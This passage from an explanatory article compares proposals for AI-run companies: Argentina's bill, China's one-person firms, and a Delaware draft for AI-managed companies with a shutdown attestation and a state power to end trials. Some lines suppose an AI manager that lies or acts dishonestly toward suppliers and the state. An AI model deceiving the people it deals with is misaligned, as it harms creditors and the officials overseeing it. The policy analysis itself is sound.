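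Argentina's government has drafted a bill that would replace company legislation in force since 1972, according to PYMNTS's *Argentina Drafts Corporate Law That Requires No Human Boss*. QOSHE's *Milei looks to lay the foundations to create ‘non-human companies’* (2026) reports that the bill would also give decentralised organisations their own legal form, and that the government had sent it to Congress by 9 June. It was still before Congress in early July.

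Like the A-corp proposal, the bill would give legal personhood to the company, not to the AI that runs it, as BusinessDay points out. It also relies on people more than Milei's article suggested. The Next Web's *Argentina's AI-run companies plan still can't do without humans* (2026) reports that an AI-run company could have no shareholders, but a human would still have to answer for its debts.

This nearly reverses Delaware's arrangement, in which there is always an owner but the owner is usually protected. Argentina would make the owner optional and hold a person responsible. In principle this is better for victims, but the responsible person may be unable to pay them. Someone who answers for a company's debts without sharing in its profits needs another reason to take the job, most obviously a fee. A company might pay someone with no savings $200 a month to take the role, and the victim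 of a $300,000 fraud could then identify the responsible person but recover very little. Whether the rule works depends on who can serve and whether that person must have assets or insurance.

It is also unclear what the profits of a company without shareholders would be for. The company could reinvest them indefinitely, and no owner would have a financial reason to close it if it started to harm people. The Buenos Aires Times editorial *Artificial Intelligence and natural stupidity* (2026) mocked the idea of such companies by asking whether their avatars will get the vote if the companies pay taxes. This is a weak objection, because ordinary companies pay taxes without voting. Companies do influence politics in other ways, but today the public can question the people behind them.

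### China's one-person companies

Several Chinese cities are encouraging a more modest model, in which a founder runs a company alone and uses AI for work that would otherwise need staff. Software does much of the operational work and perhaps some of the management, but a human still owns the business and can redirect or close it.

China's company law is also stricter with a sole owner than the Delaware draft is. A company's only shareholder is jointly liable for its debts unless they can prove that the company's property is separate from their own, so the burden of proof falls on the person who has the accounts. Under the Delaware draft, the manufacturer's case might depend on whether the AIC had enough capital on the day its manager lied, and the draft does not specify which side would have to prove this.

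The Chinese rule is also limited, because it is aimed at owners who mix their money with the company's, for example by paying their own rent from the business account. A founder who kept perfect accounts would pass the test even if the company had only $1,500, and anyone harmed by the company's AI would have to show that the founder was at fault in some other way.

### When one state allows it

If Delaware passed its bill, courts in other states, such as Ohio, would normally accept under the internal affairs rule that an AI may manage a Delaware company. The Delaware General Assembly draft would also apply Delaware law to the owner's liability, to an AIC's contracts unless they provide otherwise, and to injuries the AIC causes unless the usual rules on conflicting laws call for another jurisdiction's law.

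If one of the AIC's chairs collapsed and hurt an office worker in Ohio, those usual rules would probably point to Ohio. She would not have agreed to sue in Delaware, because she never dealt with the AIC. But the owner could rely on Delaware's shield. If the shield held, Delaware would receive the annual tax, while she or Ohio's hospitals and welfare system would bear the loss.

To protect itself, Ohio could require any AI-managed company trading there to carry insurance or name a human who answers for it, as long as it treated its own companies the same way. The trial would also give companies access only to Delaware's market and exempt them only from Delaware's rules. But the committee could make agreements with regulators in other states and countries to let AICs operate there and to admit companies from those places to the Delaware trial. If Argentina passed its bill, such an agreement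 could in principle bring its AI-run companies to Delaware.

Argentina is openly competing for these businesses, which gives some support to the warning that they will go elsewhere. But a company that registers in Buenos Aires and sells chairs in Ohio still needs customers, a bank and a way to deliver goods in the United States, and American authorities can set conditions on all of these. Delaware would lose the registration fees, but the company would still be subject to American law.

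Competition between jurisdictions could still weaken the rules. Delaware's requirements for minimum capital, records and disclosures cost money to meet, and founders who dislike them may look for a jurisdiction with fewer requirements. But states don't always loosen their rules. Wyoming allowed smart contracts to manage companies in 2021, then a year later gave the members of those companies a role in management again.

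Patibanda-Sanchez hopes eventually to take the AIC "out of the sandbox" and into permanent law. The draft's chapter on the company form contains the minimum capital, the manager's signed records and the owner's shield. A separate chapter on the trial contains the screening of applicants, the warnings to suppliers, the sworn statement that the agent can be shut down, and the Secretary of State's power to end a test at once. If legislators made only the company chapter permanent, owners would keep the shield, but a state official would have to apply to a court to stop a dishonest AI manager.
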